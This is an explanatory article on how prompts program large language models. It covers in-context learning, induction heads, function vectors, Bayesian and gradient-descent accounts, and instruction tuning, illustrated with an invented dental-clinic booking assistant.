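# Programming Language Models by Prompt: In-Context Learning and Instruction Following

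## What it means to program a model with a prompt

Programming a model with a prompt means giving a large language model a job in ordinary text instead of code. A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it is given. The same model can translate a letter, sort complaints or take bookings, depending on its input. The *prompt* is all the text the model has been given when it starts to answer, which can include instructions, worked examples, documents and earlier messages in a conversation. Writing a new prompt changes nothing inside the model. The *prompt author*, the person who writes the instructions that set up a system, needs no technical training.

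The practice became widely known in 2020 through OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion adjustable numbers, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Until then, developers usually adapted a language model to a new task by training it further on examples of that task. OpenAI's researchers left the model unchanged and wrote the task into the input, either as an instruction alone (*zero-shot*) or with a few worked examples (*few-shot*). GPT-3 did well at translation, question answering and filling in missing words, and on some tests it rivalled models trained specifically for the task. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) credits that work with the observation that a model can adapt to a new task through its input alone. This is usually called *in-context learning*. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the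 term to prompts that contain a few examples, while *From Weights to Activations* also includes prompts with only instructions. This wider definition is more useful for the systems people build today.

Those systems vary widely. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, mentions a customer service chatbot for an online shop and the "custom GPTs" that outside developers make inside ChatGPT. Other systems are *agents*, models that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as files, email or a browser. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a "harness", ordinary code that assembles the prompts, calls the tools and runs the loop. The harness supplies much of an agent's prompt automatically. Many agents read standing instruction files, which a user writes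 once and the harness loads at every start. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, documents how its coding agent also loads the working folder, the operating system and the names of the available tools. Agents are also being given larger jobs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page advertises a model that can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents.

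### From prompt to answer

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives the typical vocabulary size as 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Some vocabularies are larger. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have token numbers above 200,000, according to *Harmony Response Format* (2025), the company's guide to their input format.

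A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns during training. The first stage of training adjusts them until the model predicts the next token well across a body of text, between 1 and 20 trillion tokens by Krishnamurthy's figures. A second stage adjusts them again so that the model follows instructions and answers helpfully. After that the weights stay fixed, and the model uses the same ones for every user's request.

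Let *s* stand for the standing text that the prompt author wrote, *x* for the message that has just come in, *y* for the answer and θ for the weights. The prompt is *s* and *x* together. The model defines a probability for every possible answer, and it builds that probability up token by token:

*p*(*y* | *s*, *x*; θ) = *p*(*y*₁ | *s*, *x*; θ) × *p*(*y*₂ | *s*, *x*, *y*₁; θ) × *p*(*y*₃ | *s*, *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂; θ) × …

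At each step the model computes a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/τ)

It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The *temperature* τ controls how random the draw is. Suppose there were only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1, and about 87%, 12% and 2% at 0.5.

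So the same prompt can produce different answers on different occasions. The formula also gives every token some probability, however small, whatever the prompt contains, because the exponential of any finite number is greater than zero. An instruction never to mention prices shifts the scores just as the rest of the text does, so it can make a price extremely unlikely but can't rule one out.

The *context window* is the maximum amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic compares it to working memory, as distinct from the model's training data. Under Anthropic's counting rules, the system prompt, every message, documents, tool results and tool descriptions all take up space in the window, as does the model's answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may fill at most 922,000. Anthropic's *How large is the context window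 on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens would be about 2,500 pages.

The model keeps nothing from one request to the next. A chat seems continuous because the software sends the whole conversation again each time, with the newest message at the end. If the conversation outgrows the context window, the software has to leave some of it out. In ChatGPT, OpenAI cuts the history down to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model still has.

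### The dental clinic's booking assistant

An invented case makes this easier to follow. The receptionist at a small dental clinic wants an assistant on the clinic's website that can book, move and cancel appointments. A software supplier has connected a language model to the clinic's calendar and left an empty box labelled "Instructions". The receptionist has never written code, and types this:

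> You are the booking assistant for Millbrook Dental Clinic. You answer patients on our website and book, move and cancel appointments in the clinic calendar.
>
> 1. Give no medical advice. If a patient asks about symptoms, treatment or medicines, offer an appointment.
> 2. If a patient has a swollen face, heavy bleeding or trouble breathing, tell them to call emergency services.
> 3. Only offer times that are free in the calendar.
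> 4. Ask for the patient's full name and date of birth before you book, move or cancel anything.
> 5. Always confirm with the patient before cancelling an appointment.
> 6. Never discuss one patient's appointments with another person.
> 7. Do not quote prices. Send questions about cost to the front desk.
> 8. Answer in under 80 words.

This is a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that whoever sets up a system places ahead of the users' messages. It would take up less than one of the 2,500 pages, and it is the receptionist's entire program. No other file specifies what counts as medical advice, or whether a mother who asks about her son's appointment is "another person" under rule 6.

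### One sequence of tokens

The eight rules are only part of what the model receives before it replies to a patient. Each message in an OpenAI conversation has a role that shows where it came from, and the *Model Spec* defines five: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The names are a little confusing because OpenAI keeps the system role for its own messages, and what most people call the system prompt is sent as the developer message. For the clinic, the parts would look like this.

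| Part of the prompt | Where it comes from | Clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| System message | The model's maker | The current date, general settings |
| Developer message (the usual "system prompt") | The receptionist, with additions from the supplier | The eight rules, a description of the calendar functions |
| User message | The patient | A request to move Thursday's appointment |
| Retrieved document | Search software | The clinic's page on opening hours |
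| Tool result | The calendar program | A list of free times next week |
| Earlier assistant messages | The model | Its previous replies in the same chat |

Retrieved documents have no role of their own among the five, so they appear in tool results or user messages. OpenAI also uses the user role as a catch-all for data it wants to give the model.

A chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide explains, and the model has none of the separate compartments that the table suggests. Software joins the messages into one long string, with special marker tokens to show where each message begins and whose it is. OpenAI's format guide prints such a string in full for a question about the weather in San Francisco. The string starts with the system message and a marker that closes it. Next come the developer message, with an instruction to use a friendly tone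 and descriptions of three functions, and then the user's question. The model continues the string with a short piece of reasoning and a request to call the weather function, ending in a marker at which the surrounding software stops the model and runs the function. The software then appends the result (sunny, 20 degrees) and passes the whole string back to the model to continue.

The clinic's assistant works the same way. When a patient asks to move an appointment, the model writes a calendar request. The supplier's software carries it out and adds the free times to the string, below the receptionist's rules and the patient's message. The model then writes its reply as a continuation of the whole string.

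The markers are conventions that a model learns in training, and they differ between models. Hugging Face compares Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models that started from the same base model but use different markers; either would perform drastically worse with the wrong set. If the software omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A few tokens and the model's training in what they mean therefore separate rule 1 from a stray sentence on the opening-hours page. That training includes whose instructions take priority.

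### Compared with a program, and with retraining

The clinic's old website had a cancellation button. When a patient clicked it, a box appeared with the question "Are you sure?", and the code deleted the appointment only if the patient clicked yes. A computer executes such a rule. If the code is correct, it handles the thousandth cancellation the same way as the first, and a patient's wording cannot affect it.

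Rule 5 of the prompt is meant to produce the same behaviour in a different way. It makes the model much more likely to ask before it cancels, but how much more likely has to be measured. Even if the assistant broke one of its rules in only one reply out of a thousand, at 200 replies a day the clinic would see a breach about every five days. OpenAI makes a similar distinction for output formats. A developer can describe the required format in the prompt, but the description only influences the model. Guaranteeing the format takes separate code that enforces it while the model is drawing tokens. This code sets the probability of a forbidden token to exactly zero, which the softmax formula can't do.

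The clinic's supplier could back up several of the eight rules in this way. The calendar program can reject a time that isn't free and block the deletion of an appointment until the patient has pressed a button. A few lines of code can count the words in a reply and send it back if it is over the limit. The supplier can't back up Rule 1 this way, because no short program can tell medical advice from a friendly remark about toothache. For rules like that, which tend to matter most, the clinic depends on how the model interprets the text.

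This dependence lets the assistant handle requests that no programmer foresaw. The old button could handle only a click, but a patient can write to the assistant that Thursday is no good because the baby is ill, ask for a time after the school run next week, and get a sensible offer.

The other way to give a model a job is *fine-tuning*, which changes the model's weights through further training. The clinic would need to collect example conversations and pay for a training run, and would end up with its own model. Ostermann and colleagues compare the two methods. Prompting needs little data or computing power, and the prompt's author can undo it by deleting a line, but its reliability is mixed because results vary with the phrasing and the order of examples. Fine-tuning usually improves performance on its target task dependably, but it is expensive, hard to reverse and liable to damage the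 model's existing abilities.

Many prompt authors are losing the option to fine-tune. OpenAI lists fine-tuning as unsupported for GPT-6 Astra. It also closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Anyone with the skill can still fine-tune a model whose weights are free to download, but that doesn't help someone like a receptionist who only has a text box to type into.

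The weights in the formula are fixed only until the supplier changes models. OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, six months after giving notice, and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. It advises customers to run typical requests through both models and compare the results before they switch. The clinic's eight rules would stay the same word for word, but θ would change, so even careful tests that a receptionist ran in the spring would have been on the old model.

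When a chatbot that only talks breaks a rule, the result is a bad sentence. The clinic's assistant can delete an appointment, and agents with access to email and files can do things that, as the *Model Spec* notes, are difficult or impossible to reverse. More and more people, like the receptionist, have a job to hand over and must describe it in ordinary language. How far can they rely on those instructions?

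## How a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt

A prompt author who finds a rule hard to put into words can show the model a few worked examples. Suppose the dental clinic's receptionist wants each incoming message tagged 1 or 2, so that the supplier's software can sort them, and adds these lines to the prompt:

> My crown fell out at lunch, no rush! → 1
>
> I am FURIOUS about the parking. → 2
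>
> Sorry to bother you, my gum has bled since Sunday. → 1

The lines contain no mention of urgency, but most people would guess that 1 marks a message a dentist should see soon. A language model can often infer the same thing. Some researchers have looked for the parts of the network responsible. Others have described the behaviour mathematically, as weighing evidence or as a kind of training that happens while the model processes the prompt.

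### Induction heads

Today's language models are mostly *transformers*, networks that hold a list of numbers for each token in the prompt and revise it layer by layer. *Attention heads* are the parts that move information from one position to another. For the token at position *i*, a head divides its attention among the positions up to *i*, in shares *a*ᵢⱼ that add up to 1. It takes some information *v*ⱼ from each position and adds the weighted total to the list at position *i*:

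*output*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

Training determines what each attention head attends to and what information it passes on. Two heads in different layers can together continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting C after the tokens A B C A B.

1. A head in an early layer copies to each position a note of the token just before it. Position 2 now holds "B, after A", position 3 "C, after B", position 4 "A, after C" and position 5 "B, after A".
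2. A head in a later layer is working at position 5, where the current token is B. It looks for an earlier position with the note "after B" and finds position 3.
3. The later head copies the token at position 3, which raises the score of C as the next token.

The later head, called an *induction head*, depends on the earlier one because position 3 at first holds only C, with no information about the B before it. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two heads to match items with labels, and could see this division of labour directly in its weights. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes the same circuit, in which the first layer binds each item to its label and the second finds the right pair and copies the label.

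In larger models the match can be much looser. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, examined a head in Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, while the model read pairs of fruits and animals. At the word "grape" the head attended to the words that had followed other fruits. Some heads also use the wider context. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, gave a model a passage about seeing the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate bridge in San Francisco. The passage then mentioned the Alamo again and stopped at the word "San". An induction head in a late layer attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while one in an early layer split its attention about evenly between the two.

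Researchers test whether in-context learning depends on these heads by disabling them. Crosbie and Shutova first fed their models a repeating sequence of random tokens, which the models could not have memorised, and ranked every head by how strongly it attended to the token that had followed the current one in the previous repetition. They then replaced the output of the top heads with an average taken from unrelated text. In one task, the model had to label four-letter strings "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. In another, the correct label was "Foo" for a fruit and an animal, and "Bar" for a piece of furniture and a profession. Guessing would score 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent after ten examples.

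| Model and task | All heads working | Top 1% of induction heads disabled | Random 1% disabled | Top 3% of induction heads disabled | Random 3% disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

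One per cent of the heads in Llama-3-8B is about ten of 1,024. Without them, the model also gained less from examples in ordinary language tasks. It was worse at judging whether a film review was positive with ten examples than with none. Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads running and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one. In most settings, accuracy on the letter and word tasks fell about as much as it had when the heads were removed, which links the damage to the loss of the match-and-copy pattern itself.

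Saanum and colleagues got a stronger result on sequences with nested repetition. Without their induction heads, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and the 3-billion-weight version also got much worse but stayed above chance. Induction heads matter for speech too. In *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) studied a model built on Llama-2-7B that learned to read a sentence aloud from a single example. Disabling its top induction heads removed that ability completely.

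Induction heads form early in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues, linked their sudden appearance to a jump in how much a model gains from earlier text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for the moment it happens. If each training step uses *B* passages of *C* tokens, the heads form after about

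*N* = *e*^13.26 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

tokens. With 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, that is about 820 million tokens, within the first thousandth of a training run on a trillion. The size of the model made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights. Repetition in the text did make a difference. No induction heads formed when only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair of tokens, or when the passages were 16 tokens or shorter.

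Muşat and colleagues studied the same question theoretically, using a simplified two-layer transformer whose weights all start at zero. They proved that training can move the weights in only 19 directions, however large the model. Experiments showed that three of these directions were enough to form an induction head. The three always develop in the same order, and the time they take grows with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues, by contrast, found that induction heads formed in fewer training steps when passages were longer. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the simplified model learns from one prediction per sequence, while a real one learns from every token.

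### Function vectors

Copying can't account for every task. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" the right answer is Cairo, which appears nowhere in the prompt. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether a model has to learn copying before it can do such tasks. They trained two models with a billion weights each on the same text, but one got no training signal from any token it could have predicted by copying an earlier pair. This removed 31.7% of the signal. The altered model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the normal model's. In a control run, dropping the same number of tokens at random barely affected repetition.

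On 34 tasks that call for a new answer, however, the altered model scored 19.5% on average and the normal one 20.6%. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples that never contained the right answer, the altered model scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%. Part of the normal model's earlier score had come from copying answers out of the examples. The altered model still had some weak induction heads, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could do these tasks without any.

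Another mechanism, which Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues discovered independently in 2023, fits these tasks better. A *function vector* is a list of numbers that represents a task, such as "give the opposite", separately from any particular word. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, explain how to extract one. Run a model on many prompts of the type "hot → cold, big → small, up →" and record each head's average output. Next, shuffle the answers, so that "hot" leads to "small" and the examples no longer show the task. Then replace one head's output with its recorded average and see how far the correct answer recovers:

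score of a head = *P*(correct answer | shuffled examples, average put in) − *P*(correct answer | shuffled examples)

Heads with high scores carry information about the task. The function vector is the sum of their average outputs. Adding it to a model's activations about a third of the way through the layers can make the model produce opposites even though the examples in the prompt are useless. Yin and Steinhardt found that adding the vector restored most of the lost accuracy in nearly all the models they tested.

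Yin and Steinhardt also compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion weights. Disabling either kind reduced accuracy, though function-vector heads mattered more. But a few heads do both jobs, and many others do a little of each, so they then disabled induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. In models above a billion weights, this reduced accuracy no more than disabling random heads did. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two kinds mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap widened with size.

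This seems to contradict Crosbie and Shutova's results, but their experiments made no exception for heads that do both jobs. The tasks also differ. In the letter task, both possible answers are in the prompt, and a model can do well by copying the right label. Yin and Steinhardt took most of their tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, in which many answers have to come from the model's own knowledge. The evidence therefore favours function vectors as the main mechanism for tasks that draw on this knowledge in larger models, and induction heads for continuing a pattern. However, Yin and Steinhardt's largest model was far smaller than GPT-3, and the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

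The two are also related in development. In the Pythia models, a family whose training snapshots are published, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying is a stepping stone to the more abstract mechanism. Şahin and colleagues' results weaken that idea, because function-vector heads formed in their altered model too.

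Some of these heads push the model away from the answer the examples imply. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave Pythia models four labelled pairs of numbers and asked for the label of a fifth. In "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3," the hidden rule is that A marks a sum above 7, so the answer is A. Some of the heads that responded to the labels raised the score of the right answer, while others lowered it. Disabling the heads that lowered it improved accuracy in all six combinations of model and task, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the smallest model, with 410 million weights, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 61.4%. A head's effect can depend on the task. One group that lowered the score of right answers in a number task raised it when the model had to give opposites. The models were barely better than guessing before any heads were disabled, so the result shows that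 some heads can reduce accuracy but is weak evidence of how often this happens in a large model.

### Examples as evidence

Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a model treats examples as evidence about which task it is facing. During training it has met many kinds of text, each produced by some hidden process. From a few examples it works out which process is likely to have produced them, then continues accordingly. This is Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical rule for updating a belief on evidence:

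*P*(task | examples) = *P*(task) × Πᵢ *P*(exampleᵢ | task) / Σ over all tasks of the same product

*P*(task) is the *prior*, how likely the task was before any examples, and the result on the left is the *posterior*. The rule as written assumes the examples are independent of one another once the task is fixed.

Suppose the model considers two possible tasks for the receptionist's three lines. If the task is sorting by mood, a 1 marks a patient who sounds upset. If it is sorting by urgency, a 1 marks an urgent problem. Sorting messages by mood is common, so that task has a prior of 0.9, and the urgency task has a prior of 0.1. The calm patient with the lost crown got a 1. Suppose someone sorting by mood would give that label with probability 0.2, and someone sorting by urgency would give it with probability 0.8. The example is then four times as likely under the urgency task. If the same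 is true of the other two examples, each of the three multiplies the odds in favor of the urgency task by four.

| Examples read | Odds, urgency to mood | Posterior for urgency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 4 : 9 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 16 : 9 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 64 : 9 | 0.88 |

For the next message the model averages over both tasks:

*P*(label | message, examples) = Σ over tasks *P*(label | message, task) × *P*(task | examples)

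Suppose that message is an angry complaint about a bill, with nothing urgent in it. The mood task gives a 1 with probability 0.8 and the urgency task with probability 0.2. Weighting these probabilities by the tasks' posteriors gives about a 27% chance that the complaint is wrongly marked urgent, even though all three examples favored the urgency task. Two more examples of the same strength would raise the urgency task's posterior to 0.99.

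Xie and colleagues supported the idea with transformers trained on artificial text from mixtures of hidden Markov models, simple random processes in which an unseen state influences each token. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) ran a stricter test by comparing the model's output with the exact posterior, which they could calculate. Each sequence showed pairs of numbers from 0 to 15. In half the sequences, the second number in every pair was the first plus the same amount, wrapping round at 16, so 3 → 8 came with 10 → 15. In the other half, the pairing was random, with no number used twice.

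One pair can't distinguish a fixed shift from a random pairing. If the rule is a shift, the first pair determines the answer in the second, while a random pairing would produce that answer only 1 time in 15. After two pairs that fit a shift, the posterior probability of a shift is 15/16, or about 0.94, and after three it is 0.995. A transformer with 2.8 million weights came close to these figures, with an average error of 0.12 bits in its uncertainty about the next answer. The error fell to 0.01 bits on mappings that undo themselves, in which 3 → 7 guarantees 7 → 3.

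When Dalal and colleagues replaced the numbers with symbols whose meanings changed in every sequence, the model still recognised the self-undoing mappings but failed completely on the shifts. A model with 316 million weights also failed. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would do equally well with either notation. Leading commercial models behaved in a roughly Bayesian way on the same tasks, but their probabilities were about 55 times further from the correct values than those of the small specialised model. Dalal and colleagues treat this measurement as approximate.

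### Examples as training data

Ordinary training works by *gradient descent*. It measures a model's error on some examples, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Several groups have shown that a transformer can reproduce the effect of these steps in a *forward pass*, the calculation that turns a prompt into an answer, without changing its weights.

A small case shows how. Suppose the examples are pairs (*x*, *y*) and the task is to find a number *w* such that *y* = *wx*. Start from *w* = 0 and measure the error as half the sum of the squared differences. One step of size η gives

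*w* = η Σᵢ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

and the prediction for a new input *x*\* is

*wx*\* = η Σᵢ *y*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ*x*\*)

The second formula has the same form as an attention head. The products *x*ᵢ*x*\* measure how well each example matches the new input, as attention shares do, and the answers *y*ᵢ are the information to collect. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.1 and a new input of 3, the prediction is 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3, while the correct answer is 6. A second step raises the prediction to 4.5 and a third to 5.25, and additional layers of the network can carry out these steps.

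Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one attention layer can perform a step of this kind, and found that training could give a transformer the same weights they had constructed by hand. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) reviews the results that followed. Akyürek and colleagues proved that transformers can carry out gradient descent and ridge regression, a standard way to fit a line while favouring small weights, and showed that trained transformers gave answers close to those of these methods. Ahn and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer with the best possible weights carries out exactly one step of gradient descent, adjusted to the typical spread of the inputs.

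These proofs apply to a narrow class of models and mostly to linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation to numbers. Von Oswald's construction and Ahn's proof use linear attention, which omits the softmax that makes attention shares add up to 1. Dai and colleagues have argued that GPT-style language models do something similar with text, but their evidence is a resemblance between two sets of outputs, which is much weaker than the proofs for the simple case.

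A theorem by Dherin and colleagues (2025) covers standard transformer blocks. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, restate it. A block passes the output of its attention heads to a layer with a weight matrix *W*. Let *a* be the attention output without a certain piece of the prompt, such as the three examples, and *a* + δ the output with it. Now delete the examples and change the matrix by

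Δ = *W*δ*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

The new matrix turns *a* into *Wa* + *W*δ, the same result the old matrix gives for *a* + δ. With a matching correction to the block's final output, this change of weights has the same effect as the examples. The change to the matrix is *rank-one*, meaning it can be written as a single column of numbers times a single row.

The theorem is exact, but it holds for any text, including nonsense, so it doesn't show that the implied change makes the model better at anything. The change also differs for every token. Mazzawi and colleagues averaged such changes into one permanent edit of Gemma 3 1B. The edited model added and multiplied lists of numbers without the instruction as accurately as the original did with it. But it named capital cities correctly only 47.6% of the time, compared with 79.0% for the original with its prompt.

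### Wrong labels and new tasks

Both mathematical accounts leave open how much a model learns from its examples. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, distinguish *skill recognition*, in which the model uses the examples to identify something it learned in training, from *skill learning*, in which it learns a new rule from the prompt. If models are only capable of skill recognition, the receptionist can't use examples to teach the model a sorting scheme the clinic invented.

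Min and colleagues reported evidence for recognition in 2022. When they replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks often fell only modestly. The examples still showed which labels were available, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out the answer, and for familiar tasks that was most of what the models needed. A prompt author can easily assume that an assistant sorts well because of the labels in its three examples, when it might have sorted almost as well with those labels scrambled.

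Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly by flipping the labels in the examples, for example by labelling every positive review "negative". A model that only recognised the task would still label reviews correctly. Larger models followed the flipped labels and could also learn labels unrelated to the task, as Crosbie and Shutova note. Flipped labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn a new task, though, because "judge the mood and swap the answer" combines two things the model can already do.

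Invented categories are harder to explain as recognition. In Crosbie and Shutova's word-pair task, Llama-3-8B had to learn that a fruit paired with an animal is "Foo" and furniture paired with a profession is "Bar". Without examples, it guessed at random. With ten, it scored 99.4%, although no example repeated the question's word pair. Meaningless labels were harder for it to learn with film reviews and other ordinary texts, where it beat chance on only three of the seven tasks.

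The cleanest evidence comes from small transformers trained only on numbers. Garg and colleagues trained them on sequences from randomly drawn linear functions, then tested them on newly drawn ones. The models predicted the new functions' values about as well as standard statistical methods, even though they had almost certainly never seen those exact functions in training. They had, however, seen many functions of the same family. The claim that examples only call up known tasks is therefore too strong for individual rules but more plausible for families of rules. A model can pick up the clinic's private tagging scheme if the scheme combines distinctions the model already makes, such as urgent and routine. Learning many new facts from a long document is a different problem. A model that follows whatever its examples have in common can also pick up harmful behaviour from them.

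### Leftover examples

Old examples accumulate in prompts. If the clinic first tagged messages by mood and switched to urgency in the summer, the receptionist may well have added the new examples below the old ones. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) measured how much such leftover examples harm a model's answers. They trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions, but never mixed the two in one training sequence. Each test prompt then gave up to 20 linear examples, followed by up to 20 quadratic ones and a quadratic question.

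When the prompt contained no linear examples, a few quadratic ones brought the error almost to zero. The error rose with the number of linear examples. Adding more quadratic examples reduced it again, but each one helped less than the one before. Recovery also depended on how the models had been trained. Models trained on linear functions first and quadratic ones afterwards recovered fastest, but did much worse when the test switched from quadratic to linear. Models trained on the two families in random order throughout recovered least.

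The Bayesian rule predicts part of this. If three old mood examples, each four times likelier under the mood task, come before the receptionist's three lines, the odds for urgency start at 1 : 576 instead of 1 : 9, and it takes six new examples instead of three to reach a posterior of 0.88. But according to several studies that Rød and colleagues cite, the order of the examples can make a large difference. The rule predicts no difference, because it multiplies the evidence together. It also assumes that one task produced all the examples, and a model whose training contained no switches between tasks has had little opportunity to learn otherwise.

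Rød and colleagues caution against applying their figures to commercial language models, but they cite a related test by Coleman and colleagues on Vicuna-13B, a chat model with 13 billion weights. The model answered every question correctly when each short story had its own prompt, and about 75% when eight stories shared one. Summarising the earlier stories did not help, but deleting the oldest ones could keep accuracy stable. For the clinic, this suggests deleting the mood examples instead of adding a note that they are out of date.

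### Which accounts are compatible

Most of these accounts describe the same behaviour at different levels. Bayes' rule specifies which answer the evidence supports, gradient descent is one procedure for finding it, and attention heads are the parts of the model that could carry out that procedure. In simple cases, these descriptions demonstrably agree. Ridge regression, which Akyürek and colleagues found transformers can perform, gives the same predictions as Bayesian inference when the prior and the noise both follow a bell curve. Edelman and colleagues, whose work Aoyama and colleagues summarise, showed that induction heads can produce the best possible Bayesian prediction for sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. A function vector could be the form in which a larger model stores the task it has inferred, although none of these experiments has shown that. Dherin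 and colleagues' theorem is compatible with these accounts because it holds whatever the attention heads compute.

Some of the stronger claims about in-context learning conflict with other findings. Induction heads can't be the main source of few-shot learning in general if models with more than a billion weights perform almost as well without the induction heads that have no other function. A model isn't an exact Bayesian reasoner if its answers depend on the order of its examples, or if it fails when unfamiliar symbols replace familiar numbers. The proofs about regression also don't cover the receptionist's original eight rules, because those rules contain no examples. A model that only continues text might continue "Do not quote prices" by writing a ninth rule. Its makers train it on instructions so that it obeys the eight it already has.

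## How training makes a model follow written instructions

GPT-3 was not trained to follow instructions, and it sometimes responded to an instruction by writing more of them. In an example OpenAI published in January 2022, GPT-3 wrote four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) attributes such failures to GPT-3's training, which taught it to predict the next word of internet text rather than do what a user wants. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was predicting how the text would continue if it came from a random web page. On such a page, the request could easily be the first item in a list of exercises.

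### Fine-tuning on tasks written as instructions

*Instruction tuning* is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, each with a correct answer. For an instruction *x* with the answer *y*, training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

*loss* = −log *p*(*y* | *x*; θ)

The loss falls from about 1.6 to 0.2 as the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The model is still learning to predict tokens, but in this training text every instruction is followed by an answer.

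Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tried this on a Google model with 137 billion weights and called the result FLAN. They took 62 existing datasets and wrote ten templates for each. A template could, for example, turn a pair of English and French sentences into a request for a translation. To see whether FLAN had learned to follow instructions in general, they grouped the datasets by type of task and tested it only on types they had left out of its training. Given only instructions, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on ten.

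When Wei and colleagues trained the model on the same inputs and answers without the instructions, it did much worse on new tasks. Adding more types of task to the training generally helped. Instruction tuning improved performance on new tasks in models with 68 and 137 billion weights but reduced it in those with 8 billion or fewer. That threshold doesn't hold for every kind of model. T0, an 11-billion-weight model from the BigScience research project, was trained in a similar way with many different prompts. According to *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), which introduced it, T0 often outperformed models many times its size. The survey *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023) puts the size difference at up to 16 times.

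### Learning from human preferences

FLAN and T0 learned mostly from academic datasets, which suit tasks with a short correct answer. But in a sample of prompts from OpenAI's customers, 45.6% were requests to write something and only 3.5% were requests to classify something. Although a product description or bedtime story has no single correct version, people can usually tell which of two they prefer.

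In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used such judgments to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors as labellers and trained the model in three steps.

1. Labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labellers ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. From rankings on 33,000 prompts, a second model, the *reward model*, learned to give each answer a score *r* that predicts which one people prefer.
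3. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts, and *reinforcement learning* adjusted its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

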